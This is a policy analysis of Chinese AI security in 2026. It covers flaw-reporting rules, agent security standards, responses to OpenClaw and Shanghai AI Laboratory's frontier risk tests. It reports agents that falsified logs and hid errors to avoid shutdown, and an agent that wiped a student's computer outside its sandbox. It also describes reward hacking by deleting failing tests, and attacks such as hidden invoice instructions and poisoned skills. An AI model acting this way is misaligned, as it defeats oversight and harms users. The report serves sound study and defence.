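By autumn 2026, state bodies were also testing whether AI could find unknown flaws. In October, CAICT published the first results of an evaluation of flaw-finding agents, and a system from the cybersecurity company 360 was the first to pass, according to 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026).

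The state has also been building permanent channels for reporting AI flaws, which could matter more than occasional contests. On 22 September 2026, a conference in Chongqing announced the first technical support organisations for a national AI security vulnerability database, as 重庆日报's *如何应对人工智能安全漏洞* (2026) reports. They include the cybersecurity firms 360 and Venustech. 新浪财经's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026) links the new database to CNNVD, an existing national database of software flaws, and reports that 360 was selected for its work in finding, warning about and reporting AI flaws.

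MIIT has a separate system, the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), which CAICT built with the ministry's industrial information security centre and other bodies. It has a specialist section for AI products, according to 中华网's *聚铭网络成功入选工信部NVDB通用网络产品安全漏洞专业库技术支撑单位* (2026). On 10 November 2026, NVDB and 18 platforms that collect flaws from hackers signed a voluntary code of 18 articles. The code covers how the platforms register with the government, manage their users, run events, and assess and publish flaws, according to 钛媒体's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). A company that wants its model crowd-tested could use one of these platforms without waiting for CNCERT to organise another test.

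### The 48-hour reporting rule

NVDB opened on 1 September 2021, the day China's rules on security flaws in network products took effect. MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security had issued the rules that July. A company that learns of a flaw in a network product it makes must report the flaw to MIIT's platform within two days. The report must identify the product and affected versions and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, its possible harm and how widely it applies. The company must also check the flaw and repair it promptly, but the rules set no fixed deadline for repair.

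The rules define network products as including hardware and software, and do not mention AI models. MIIT evidently accepts reports about AI products, since NVDB has a section for them, but that does not make every bad answer reportable. The likely position for four kinds of flaw is:

| Flaw | Duty to fix it | Report to MIIT within two days |
|---|---|---|
| Security bug in an app that the company distributes | Yes | Yes |
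| Security bug in the servers running a chatbot | Yes | Probably not, if the company only operates the service |
| Prompt that makes a public chatbot produce illegal content | Yes | Unclear |
| Model that deceives its user | No clear duty | Probably not |

Most of the 104 conventional flaws from the 2025 crowd test therefore fit the rules better than the 177 model flaws. MIIT could clarify the rules by stating which model failures count as security flaws. It would need to choose carefully, because a developer could not realistically report every successful jailbreak within two days.

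### Faster repair and early knowledge

The main argument for the rule is that many companies use the same software components, so when one company reports a flaw in a component, MIIT can warn the others and press slow ones to repair their products. The ministry says NVDB is meant to pool information on threats and flaws to support assessment and repair. A short deadline also makes it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing flaw.

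The concern is that the state learns of many flaws before anyone has fixed them. Companies often need more than two days to write and distribute a fix, and they can start on one without the ministry's help. Under the rules, MIIT's platform passes reports to CNCERT and to a centre run by the police. In 2023 the researchers Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced a route from this system to an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that carries out hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' growing use of unknown flaws probably reflected the new rule. The timing is consistent with this, but the evidence is circumstantial, since the hackers could have found the flaws themselves or bought them.

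Both sides can cite the case of Log4j, a widely used open-source program. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in it and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. MIIT later suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. An earlier report would have given MIIT about two more weeks to prepare Chinese users, but it would also have let the Chinese government know about a serious flaw in computer systems worldwide during that time.

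Early knowledge of flaws in a Chinese chatbot probably gives the state little new power, because the CAC can already question the company that runs it. AI systems that find flaws in other people's software are a bigger worry. 360 says its AI has found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office (Insurance Journal, *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*, 2026). By June 2026 the government had confirmed 105 flaws (TechRadar, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*, 2026). This makes 360's claims more credible, but also means officials have seen at least some of the findings.

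Zhipu's public ledger of software flaws lists 2,436, 1,097 of them rated high or critical. The flaws affect software including Linux and Apple's Safari browser. Only 53 are public. Flaws are normally kept secret while developers prepare fixes, and the ledger does not show whether any government has received the other 2,383. Several of the public entries have CNNVD numbers, but CNNVD also numbers flaws that are already public, so the numbers are not evidence that it knew about these flaws before they were published.

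The two-day duty applies to the company that makes the product, so Zhipu does not have to tell MIIT about a flaw it finds in Linux, though the rules encourage it to. A Chinese company that sells products containing the flawed code would have to report the flaw once it found out. The rules also forbid anyone from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Zhipu can therefore tell the maintainers of Linux what its model has found, but it cannot share those details with a foreign testing body such as CAISI until they are public.

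## Standards and tests for AI agents

CNCERT's 2025 crowd test covered AI agents as well as chatbots. A flaw in an agent can do more damage because the agent can take actions. For example, a small company might use an agent to read the office mailbox, pick out invoices, check them against past orders and pay them from the company's bank account. An attacker could try to redirect a payment by sending an invoice with a false notice, hidden in white text, that the supplier has changed banks.

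If a chatbot relied on that line, it would give a wrong answer, and an employee might notice before paying anyone. The office agent has permission to make payments and a tool for making them, and nobody reviews each step, so it sends the money. It may also save the false account number in its memory and use it again next month.

The filing test in GB/T 45654-2025 would miss all this because it scores the content of single answers. Testers have to check what an agent did over a whole job, because even small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Shanghai AI Laboratory has built a benchmark from records of whole jobs. It contains 500 human-checked interactions and about 1,575 different tools, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent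 threats* (2026).

Attackers can also keep trying. If an agent resists 999 out of every 1,000 malicious emails, someone who sends it 1,000 different ones has about a 63% chance of getting at least one payment.

### The four agent risks in Framework 3.0

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework includes a separate risk management framework for agents in Appendix 2. The appendix is nine pages long in the Chinese text, compared with three for the appendix on grading. The main text sorts agent risks into four groups: identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory.

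TC260 lists hijacked credentials, impersonation and excessive authorisation under identity and permissions. The office agent only needs to pay known suppliers. If the company gives it the finance director's bank login, anyone who takes over the agent can empty the account. A separate login with a payment limit and a list of approved payees would greatly reduce the possible loss. The separate login would also show whether the agent or the director made a payment. China Youth Daily reported in October 2026 that Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, wants agents to have traceable digital identities because agents cannot bear legal responsibility and the people or organisations behind them must.

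Planning risks include misreading the user's intention, drifting from the task and having the goal hijacked. For example, an employee who tells the agent to "clear the overdue invoices" wants it to pay them, but the agent might delete the reminders from the mailbox. Testers check for misreading by giving unclear orders and seeing whether the agent asks for clarification before acting. Hijacking needs a different test, which uses a prompt injection like the hidden line in the invoice.

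The risks in tool use come from poisoned tools, hijacked tools and contaminated replies. If an attacker has altered the database of suppliers' bank details, an agent can follow every rule and still pay a thief. Poisoned add-ons are a proven danger for coding agents. An attack called SkillJect hides malicious code in the helper scripts of a "skill" package and puts innocent-looking instructions in its documentation. AI Safety in China reports that the attack succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for a cruder version. CAICT's April 2026 test of skills covers such packages.

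An agent's memory can retain information it should have deleted, distort information, or leak it. An attacker can also plant false entries, such as a wrong account number. An accountant might spot the resulting fraudulent payment and recover the money without knowing that the number is still in the agent's memory. Testers who start every trial with a fresh agent would miss this. They need to plant the false number in one session and look for its effects in a later one.

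### The agent standards at TC260

TC260 named agent safety as one of six priorities for its AI safety standards in 2026. It has also published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats to agents' perception, planning, memory and action, and suggests countermeasures for each. The report proposes eight standards, six of them as priorities for the next one to two years.

| Document | Stage reached in 2026 |
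|---|---|
| Basic security requirements for agent applications (mandatory) | On SAC's national plan, with China Mobile leading the drafting |
| Security framework for agents | Drafting under way by spring; first on the report's priority list |
| Security requirements for agents' data processing | Proposal introduced at the Zhuhai meeting |
| Guidelines on protecting AI users' personal information | Proposal introduced at the Zhuhai meeting |
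| Standards on testing agents, connecting them, having them work together and classifying their uses | Proposed in the report |
| Practice guide on deploying OpenClaw | Draft published |

The mandatory standard will matter most for the office agent. The standard applies to agents that run on phones, computers, wearables or in the cloud and can call system or local tools to carry out operations. It places duties on manufacturers, developers and operators. According to SESEC, the text covers identity, permissions, tool calls, data use, human intervention in high-risk operations, log retention, monitoring and emergency shutdown. The objection that nobody has clearly defined an agent matters in practice. For example, the maker of a mail program with a button for drafting and sending replies would want to know whether its program counts as an agent before the standard takes effect.

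The China Software Industry Association's standard on the security of agents' actions, T/SIA065-2025, took effect on 10 October 2025, before the mandatory standard. Association standards are voluntary, so it puts much less pressure on companies than the mandatory one will.

### Derived data and the double human check

The proposal on agents' data processing is the most detailed of these texts on how agents handle data. It covers every stage from collection to deletion and applies to organisations that design, develop, deploy or run agent applications.

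It requires checks whenever the agent retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to long-term memory. The system must confirm each time that the agent is acting within its authorisation and using no more data than it needs. The agent may pass on only the minimum necessary context, and only to approved recipients. For example, to pay an invoice, the bank's tool needs the amount, the payee and a reference number, but not an email thread containing the supplier's personal information.

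The rule on derived data has the widest consequences. An agent's summaries, tags, vectors (lists of numbers that represent a document's meaning) and memory entries carry the same security requirements as the data they came from. For example, if an employee emails a hospital bill for reimbursement and the agent notes in its memory that the employee has diabetes, the company must protect that note like the bill, even though it contains none of the bill's text. If the company has to delete the bill, it should delete the note too.

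To follow this rule, a developer has to record where each memory came from. That is fairly easy for a note based on one email but harder for a weekly summary based on 50, because one of the 50 may carry stricter duties than the rest. The developer could split the summary by source or apply the strictest duties to all of it, which is safe but may make it useless to most staff.

High-impact uses, which involve critical infrastructure, state authorities or automated high-risk operations, call for stronger controls, including a compulsory check by two people "where necessary". Our office doesn't run critical infrastructure and isn't a state authority, so the two-person check would apply only if its payments counted as high-risk. A company could reasonably let the agent pay a regular 300-yuan phone bill on its own but require two signatures for a first payment to a new account.

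A second reviewer helps only by checking independently. If each reviewer misses 10% of fraudulent payments, about one in 100 would get past two independent reviewers, but 10 would get through if the second reviewer always trusted the first. The company can test which case is closer to its own by adding fake invoices to the queue.

The companion proposal on users' personal information also has some rules that are easy to test. Users must be able to opt out within four clicks of having their data used for training. They should also have a privacy mode that keeps their data from being sent to the cloud, used for training or stored long term. Data they delete must no longer appear in the system's outputs.

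### The official response to OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers or in the cloud. It spread rapidly in China in early 2026, and Concordia AI credits it with bringing agent safety into mainstream policy discussion.

On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database, NVDB, warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March CNCERT warned of malicious plugins, known software flaws, misread instructions and web pages with hidden text that could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's lobster mascot, which also warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The manual became a topic on the social network Xiaohongshu, with more than a million views.

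CNCERT then issued more practical advice, written separately for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260's draft practice guide covers the process from installation and configuration to removal, and includes advice on choosing a cloud environment. CAICT and researchers at two universities disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw and supplied a patch, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for auditing its security. Shanghai AI Laboratory has also studied OpenClaw.

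CAICT's industry alliance, AIIA, focused on cloud providers, collecting good practice and running security tests. This is sensible because a few large providers are easier to check than thousands of home computers, and a provider can fix a dangerous default setting for all its customers at once. But it does little to protect someone who installs OpenClaw on a work laptop and gives it their work email password.

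The response was impressively fast. NVDB's warning came about two months before TC260's working group on AI safety first met. But most of the response was advice on deployment, and it dealt mainly with attacks, software flaws and careless users.

### CAICT's tests of agents and smartphones

On 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which added tests for agents and agent platforms. In the first results, many on-device agents could not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. Such an agent might, for example, forward a payroll file to a stranger. CAICT has not published the failure rates, so buyers cannot tell whether these agents failed one time in 50 or one time in two.

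The AI smartphone test that ChinAI highlighted is one of the more important on CAICT's 2026 list, because a phone agent can access messages, photographs and payment apps. CAICT does not appear to have published any results by early December.

In June 2026 CAICT and Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, published a guide for assistant agents with five security levels. L1 means basic compliance, L2 adds auditing, and L3 covers protection throughout the system's life. L4 adds security for several agents or devices working together, and L5 is meant to withstand advanced, persistent attackers. In financial services, a human must review every operation involving money, and the agent must keep a full record of each transaction. Assessors review documents, check configurations, attempt break-ins and test the agent on its ordinary business tasks.

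The levels partly confuse how complex an agent is with how much protection it needs. The office agent works alone, so it doesn't need L4's coordination between agents, but it moves money and may need L5's defences. The guide also recommends giving agents a trustworthy knowledge base. The account on Xinhuanet gives Xinhua's own news archive as an example, which the agency could sell to companies that follow the guide.

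### What testers can measure now

China Mobile has published a test plan that could become important, because the company also leads the drafting of the mandatory standard. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides agent security into four dimensions and 55 metrics, and combines static checks, dynamic checks and attack-defence exercises. It is an informational draft submitted to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. It is not a Chinese standard, and the other drafters of the mandatory standard may prefer different metrics.

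Many of the requirements in the Chinese texts can already be turned into experiments on the office agent.

| Requirement | A test available now | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Order a payment to an unapproved account and see whether the system blocks it | How narrow the permissions should be for each job |
| Human approval | Count high-risk payments that go out without it | Which payments are high-risk |
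| Resistance to hidden instructions | Measure how often known attacks succeed | Attacks that nobody has yet invented |
| Duties on derived data | Plant a fact, delete the source, then search the memory | Facts blended into longer summaries |
| Emergency shutdown | Time the gap between the stop order and the last action | Whether it works on an agent that resists |
| Following the user's intention | Compare the agent's choices with those of experienced staff | Cases on which the staff disagree |

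The requirements in the upper rows are easier to measure because they concern the software around the model. A bank can write a payment limit in code and test it in minutes. But users express their intentions only in ordinary language, and Wei Tao, Ant Group's chief technology security officer, says the ambiguity of that language makes the boundaries of control hard to define.

A speaker at China's national computer congress in October proposed that AI should not set its own ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, expand its own resources or widen its own permissions. Testers can already check whether an agent has widened its own permissions, but they have no agreed way to check whether it has changed its ultimate goal.

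Officials also acknowledge gaps in more ordinary tests. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, told China Central Television in September that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Any of these problems could affect the office agent. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Outside verification of agents is still largely voluntary.

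### Attacked agents and agents that misbehave

Wei says security specialists see an agent as clever but naive and very easily misled, so they do not worry about how bad it is. Most of the Chinese requirements fit this view, since they protect the agent from stolen credentials, poisoned tools and hidden instructions.

Other Chinese research raises concerns about the agents themselves. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks that an agent could finish only by acting maliciously. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Agents that faced possible shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to stay in operation. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the misbehaviour, but changed it from strategic deception to open rule-breaking with a justification. The researchers chose dilemmas that would provoke misconduct, so 65%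 is not an estimate of how often an office agent would cheat. A Fudan University team found a similar pattern, in which weaker agents did harm through incompetence and stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour.

TC260 recognises this kind of risk, but mostly outside its four groups of agent risks. The framework's list of model risks includes taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation in order to finish a task. In the cybersecurity section, TC260 warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal could start an attack of its own. For example, if the bank's limit blocked an urgent invoice, the office agent might look for another employee's password.

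Some controls, such as a payment limit enforced by the bank, work whether an agent is hijacked, confused or dishonest. Logs are less dependable, because an agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did. The mandatory standard's rule on keeping logs therefore helps against an outside attacker but not against such an agent. The log has to be stored where the agent cannot write to it, and a tester should compare it with the agent's account of its work.

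At the October congress, Tsinghua professor Xu Ke described a case that shows why enforcement matters. A student told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky work. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and deleted all the data there. China Youth Daily takes this as evidence that agents can break through isolation. Xu's account also fits a simpler explanation, that the agent already had access to the computer and had only been told to use a sandbox. A stronger sandbox would help if the agent broke out, but if it already had access, the solution is to remove that access.

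CAICT's Benchmark 2.0 puts deception and loss of control under "frontier safety", separate from its tests of agents. Testers should combine the two sets of tests, because an agent with tools can deceive people through its actions as well as its words. They could give an office agent an invoice that it has no authority to pay, a deadline and an unguarded password, then see what it does and what it reports. The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not determine when CAICT would test the rest.

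The difference between attack and misbehaviour may also matter in court. The Supreme People's Court's guidance of September 2026 bases liability for software AI on fault, so a company that lost money would have to show more than the loss. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous the AI is, the greater the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). A provider whose agent was manipulated by a new kind of attack could argue that nobody had foreseen it. That defence would probably be weaker if the agent had used a password it found in the mailbox, since TC260 has warned developers in its framework about agents that take permissions for themselves.

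## The frontier risk framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

TC260 warns about agents that take permissions for themselves and models that hide their abilities, but it sets no level at which a developer should hold a model back. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI try to set such a level in their voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they published it in July 2025, at the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

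The lab has applied the framework to other developers' models in two technical reports, from July 2025 and February 2026. The reports cover several risks that the CAC's filing test leaves out.

### From a threat to a release decision

The framework sorts risks into four domains by cause, according to the lab's project website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders. Loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine control, though the lab also counts a gradual decline in human oversight. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgement, especially in critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off others. Systemic risks arise when institutions are poorly suited to a widely used technology.

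The assessor then describes each threat in three parts, a method the lab calls E-T-C analysis. The deployment environment (E) is where the model runs and what it can reach. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever would cause the harm, and the enabling capability (C) is what the model must be able to do.

For example, suppose a criminal gang wants to extort money from a regional water company. The environment is the company's network, with its old software and small IT staff. The gang is the threat source, and the enabling capability is the ability to find a flaw and turn it into a working attack. The threat needs all three, so the company can reduce it by replacing its software, the police by arresting the gang, and the developer by restricting access to the model.

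Next, the assessor sets a red line and a yellow line. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a red line as an intolerable threshold or unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, tied to a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. In the water example, the red line might be an AI-enabled attack that cuts off a city's supply, and the yellow line might be a model that lets a gang without expert hackers break into a network like the company's.

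In March 2024, before this framework was published, scientists from China and abroad agreed on several red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety series. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The lab's tests cover both subjects.

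Test results then place the model in a zone for each area, and the zone determines what the developer should do:

| Zone | Position | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release the model as normal and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but not the red line | Strengthen the safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

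Controlled deployment could mean offering the model only to vetted customers or keeping its weights private. The red zone applies more broadly than the CAC's filing rules, because a developer might have to stop training a model that it has never offered to the public.

### The AI-45° Law

The lab takes its guiding principle from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). The "law" is that AI safety should improve at the same pace as AI capability. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, equal progress is a 45-degree line. A developer whose models become more capable while their safeguards stay the same falls below the line.

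The angle has no exact meaning, because capability and safety have no common unit. Suppose a model gains ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a test of resistance to attack. The line rises at 45 degrees if both axes use the same scale, but at about 63 degrees if the developer counts each safety point twice. The law is useful as advice on priorities, but a developer cannot use it to decide whether to release a model.

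*Towards AI-45° Law* presents the yellow line as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's, under which a developer adds protections as its models become more capable. A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, and one above it needs more rigorous assurance. According to the paper, setting the red and yellow lines requires a scientific consensus on what the risks are and where the boundaries should be.

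### The results of July 2025

The first technical report covers 18 models: six from Alibaba, four from Meta, two each from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and Mistral. Thirteen are open-weight. The newest came out in May 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Area | What the lab tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; going from a software flaw to a working attack | All models green |
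| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; answering or refusing hazardous questions | Most models possibly yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through conversation | Most models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
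| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to follow the developer's goal while secretly pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Installing a complete working copy of itself on another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Working with other agents to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, but newer models had gradually worse safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. In cyber offence, this trend was a more useful warning than the zones, since every model was still in the green zone.

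The lab was least sure about biological and chemical risks. It could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone, and said it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment before it could make a stronger claim. None of the three zones is for models whose risk is unknown. A cautious developer would treat such a model as yellow until better tests showed otherwise, but one in a hurry could treat it as green because nobody had shown it crossed the yellow line.

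The lab did not assign collusion a zone because it could not assess collusion from the capability and risk of a single model. A fraud by ten agents depends on the model they run, how they communicate and what each can access. The seven areas cover only three of the framework's four domains, with no test for accidents.

The lab also measured general ability so that it could compare capability with risk. It used its own OpenCompass platform and Inspect, open-source testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored 87% on competition mathematics problems, compared with 53% for the company's standard model, V3. On GAIA, a test of practical tasks that often require tools, R1 scored 50% and V3 scored 20%.

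Some models have a setting that turns extended reasoning on or off, and it can greatly change their test scores. Turning reasoning on raised the mathematics score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 30% to 60%, but its GAIA score only from 56% to 60%. It lowered the GAIA score of Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b from 34% to 26%. Since the yellow results for deception and self-replication came from reasoning models, a tester who tried only one setting could put a model in the wrong zone.

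### Version 1.5 of the tests, February 2026

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates five of the seven areas. AI45Lab calls this version an incremental update, with newer models and benchmarks. Its 13 models include OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-4.7. Eight are from Chinese developers, though none is from DeepSeek.

The update does not include new tests of biological and chemical risks, the area where the lab was least sure of its 2025 results. This is a serious omission, because most models might already have crossed a line on these risks in 2025, and seven months of progress could have moved others over it.

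#### Cyber offence

The lab distinguishes two ways a model could help an attacker: "uplift", where the model assists a human hacker, and "autonomy", where it carries out the attack itself, from studying the target to achieving the final objective.

Testers measured uplift by giving models capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the player must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. The models worked in a sandbox with ordinary hacking tools. They quickly solved easy and medium puzzles, but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They also tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at finding and correcting their own mistakes.

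For autonomy, the lab added 17 complex scenarios to its PACEbench test, which now has 32 environments. It also tested a mitigation called RvB ("red team versus blue team"), in which one side repeatedly attacks a system and the other repairs it after each round. Liu and colleagues found that this raised the share of flaws the defenders fixed.

#### Persuasion and manipulation

Testers had ten newly released models try to change the opinions of other models. Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. The lab then trained models to resist persuasion, which cut the measured shift in their opinions by up to 62% without reducing their general ability.

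Both RvB and this training protect the target of an attack. In E-T-C terms, they improve the environment but leave the dangerous capability unchanged. For example, a company could use the training to stop a scammer's model from persuading its customer-service agent to give a refund, but this would not protect a pensioner who gets a phone call from the same model.

#### Strategic deception

The new experiment tested for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a small amount of bad material becomes dishonest on unrelated subjects. The lab mixed flawed examples into the data for additional training, and a share of 1% to 5% was enough to make models dishonest in this way. Reducing the share made them only slightly more honest, so Liu and colleagues regard clean data as a necessary first step but not a solution.

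The filing standard has a 96% pass mark for training data, so a developer could meet it with far more bad data than the lab needed to make a model dishonest. The standard's figure and the lab's are not directly comparable, however, because the standard concerns illegal content, and a flawed example could be legal.

#### Uncontrolled AI research and development

In 2026 the lab added tests of "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe habits as it adds to its memory and makes or collects new tools. For example, a coding agent might pass a test by deleting the part that fails, store this as a successful method, and use it again on the next job. Using an unintended shortcut like this to get a high score is called reward hacking. The lab found that reward hacking and the reuse of unsafe tools persisted at significant levels, and that reminding the agents about safety gave only "superficial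 protection".

The lab also monitored OpenClaw agents as they used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether absorbing other agents' posts would make them less safe. Liu and colleagues concluded that this "may not lead to degradation of safety performance". The result is reassuring about ordinary posts, but an attacker could write posts designed to corrupt the agents that read them.

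The tests in this area cover less than its name implies. They check models for hidden goals and undesirable tendencies, but they do not measure how much AI research a model can do without people. A regulator would need that information to follow the self-accelerating trend that TC260 describes in version 3.0 of its own framework.

#### Self-replication

The 2025 version tested whether an agent could copy its weights, code and the software it runs on to another machine. The 2026 version added a scenario in which computing resources were limited and the agent faced a persistent threat of termination. Testers looked for agents that spread to more and more resources or acted to ensure their own survival. This scenario is closer to the real concern, since a model that copies itself to avoid being shut down is more worrying than one that can copy itself when asked.

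Liu and colleagues' introduction describes mitigations for the other four areas but none for self-replication. One obvious mitigation is to keep the weights where the agent cannot read them. A company that runs its own model can do this, but this option isn't available to someone who wants to stop other people's copies of an open-weight model from spreading.

### How a score becomes a zone

Cyber offence shows how much judgement the method requires. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model crosses the yellow line in the water company example. The figures below are invented, except for the number of test environments, 32, which matches PACEbench.

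The model broke into 10 of the 32 environments (31%), and nine of those 10 contained a single machine with one known flaw. Twelve environments resembled the water company's network, where an attacker has to get through several machines in turn, and the model broke into one of them (8%). The assessor has to decide which figure is relevant. The 8% figure reflects the threat more closely but is much less certain, because one success in 12 is compatible with a true rate between under 1% and nearly 40%.

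The assessor also has to decide how many attempts to give the model. If an attack has five stages and the model gets through each one 60% of the time, it will complete the whole attack about 8% of the time (0.6^5). An attacker who makes 20 attempts would have about an 80% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Liu and colleagues' finding that models rarely recover from errors is therefore less reassuring, since an attacker can often restart the model.

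The same arithmetic explains why the yellow line has to be well below the level that would cause alarm. If the model's success rate at each stage rose from 60% to 80%, its chance of completing the attack would rise from 8% to 33%. At 90% per stage, it would be 59%. A developer that waited for frequent complete attacks before adding safeguards might have only one model generation to act.

Next, the assessor has to combine the tests. This model might attack poorly on its own but still greatly help a hacker who could get it past the stages where it fails. The gang in the example has no expert hackers, so the autonomy score is more relevant. But if the assessor had chosen a gang with one competent hacker, the same results could put the model in the yellow zone.

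Finally, the developer has to decide what to do about the zone the model falls in. If it only runs the model on its own servers, it can release a yellow-zone model with strong guardrails and tighten them later. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to make this decision before release, and should base it on the score of a version of the model with its refusals removed.

The benchmark supplies one number, but people choose the threat, the relevant tests, the number of attempts and where to draw the line. These choices are unavoidable, but two honest assessors could assign different zones based on the same test results, so each would need to publish its reasons as well as the zone.

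### Benchmark scores and real harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, which is why testers use scores. The paper distinguishes capability thresholds, such as a score on a hacking test, from risk thresholds, which concern the harm itself, for example the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. It suggests using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

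To see how difficult this is, suppose a government will let AI add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such an attack, and that 100 groups would attempt one. The model must then add no more than about one in a million to each group's yearly chance of success. Nobody knows what score on a test of laboratory procedures corresponds to that increase. The number of groups is also a guess, and if it were 1,000, the limit for each would be ten times stricter.

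Capture-the-flag scores can overstate or understate what a model could do in a real attack. The puzzles always have a solution, and usually nobody is watching for intruders, so a model may do better on them than against a defended company. But a real attacker may have more time, better tools and human help.

The hazardous knowledge tests combine capability and refusals in one score, as CAICT's coding tests do. Suppose one model knows the answers to 80% of the questions but refuses 90% of the time, while another knows 30% and never refuses. If refusals are unrelated to knowledge, the first gives a dangerous answer to 8% of questions and the second to 30%. Once someone removes the refusals, the first model's rate rises to 80%. The lab would need to base the zone for open-weight models on knowledge alone.

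The persuasion results probably overstate the danger in one respect, because the lab counts any significant change of opinion as successful persuasion, even though its definition emphasises unfair or hidden influence. A model that honestly convinced someone to see a doctor would count as successful. The tests of models persuading other models are also weak evidence about people, who may be more stubborn or may not read the whole argument.

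These objections matter less for self-replication, because a model that installs a working copy of itself on another machine has done what testers worry about, if only in a laboratory. The remaining uncertainty is how closely the test environment matches real ones, for example whether a real provider would leave the weights where the model could access them.

### Whether a model could cross the lines

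The lab calls its boundaries preliminary, and its definitions leave it somewhat unclear what counts as crossing one. If a red line is an unacceptable outcome, a model crosses it only when the harm happens, and suspending development is then too late to prevent it. If a red line is a threshold, someone has to decide which test result is evidence that the outcome has become possible. Similarly, a yellow line scenario needs a score attached to it before it can serve as a warning.

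A rule against self-replication without human approval is fairly easy to turn into a yes-or-no test, but this is much harder for a rule against "substantially" increasing someone's ability to design a weapon. One assessor might call a 20% improvement in a novice's work substantial, while another might require novices to match trained biologists.

The 2025 results also show that the framework's zones have little effect unless someone enforces them. The lab tested models that were already available, so the results could not affect their release. Most of the models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for controlled deployment, but 13 of the 18 were open-weight, so it was too late to control their deployment. The tests could guide a release only if the developer ran them beforehand and agreed in advance to accept the result.

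Results also go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, agents in December 2026 could handle tasks nearly three times as long as in January, when the lab ran its tests. AI's cyber offence capabilities have changed dramatically. The February report included GLM-4.7, and by August Zhipu was withholding the weights of GLM-5.3. Concordia AI reported the same month that risk indices on its separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold.

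The framework has some value despite these weaknesses. Even a vague line improves on TC260's catalogue when it is tied to a named action, because a developer that puts its model in the yellow zone then has to explain what it did about it. The lab also published uncomfortable results, including that safety reminders barely work. But the statement that no model had crossed a red line in 2025 depended heavily on where the lab drew the lines, and it deserves less confidence than the individual test results.

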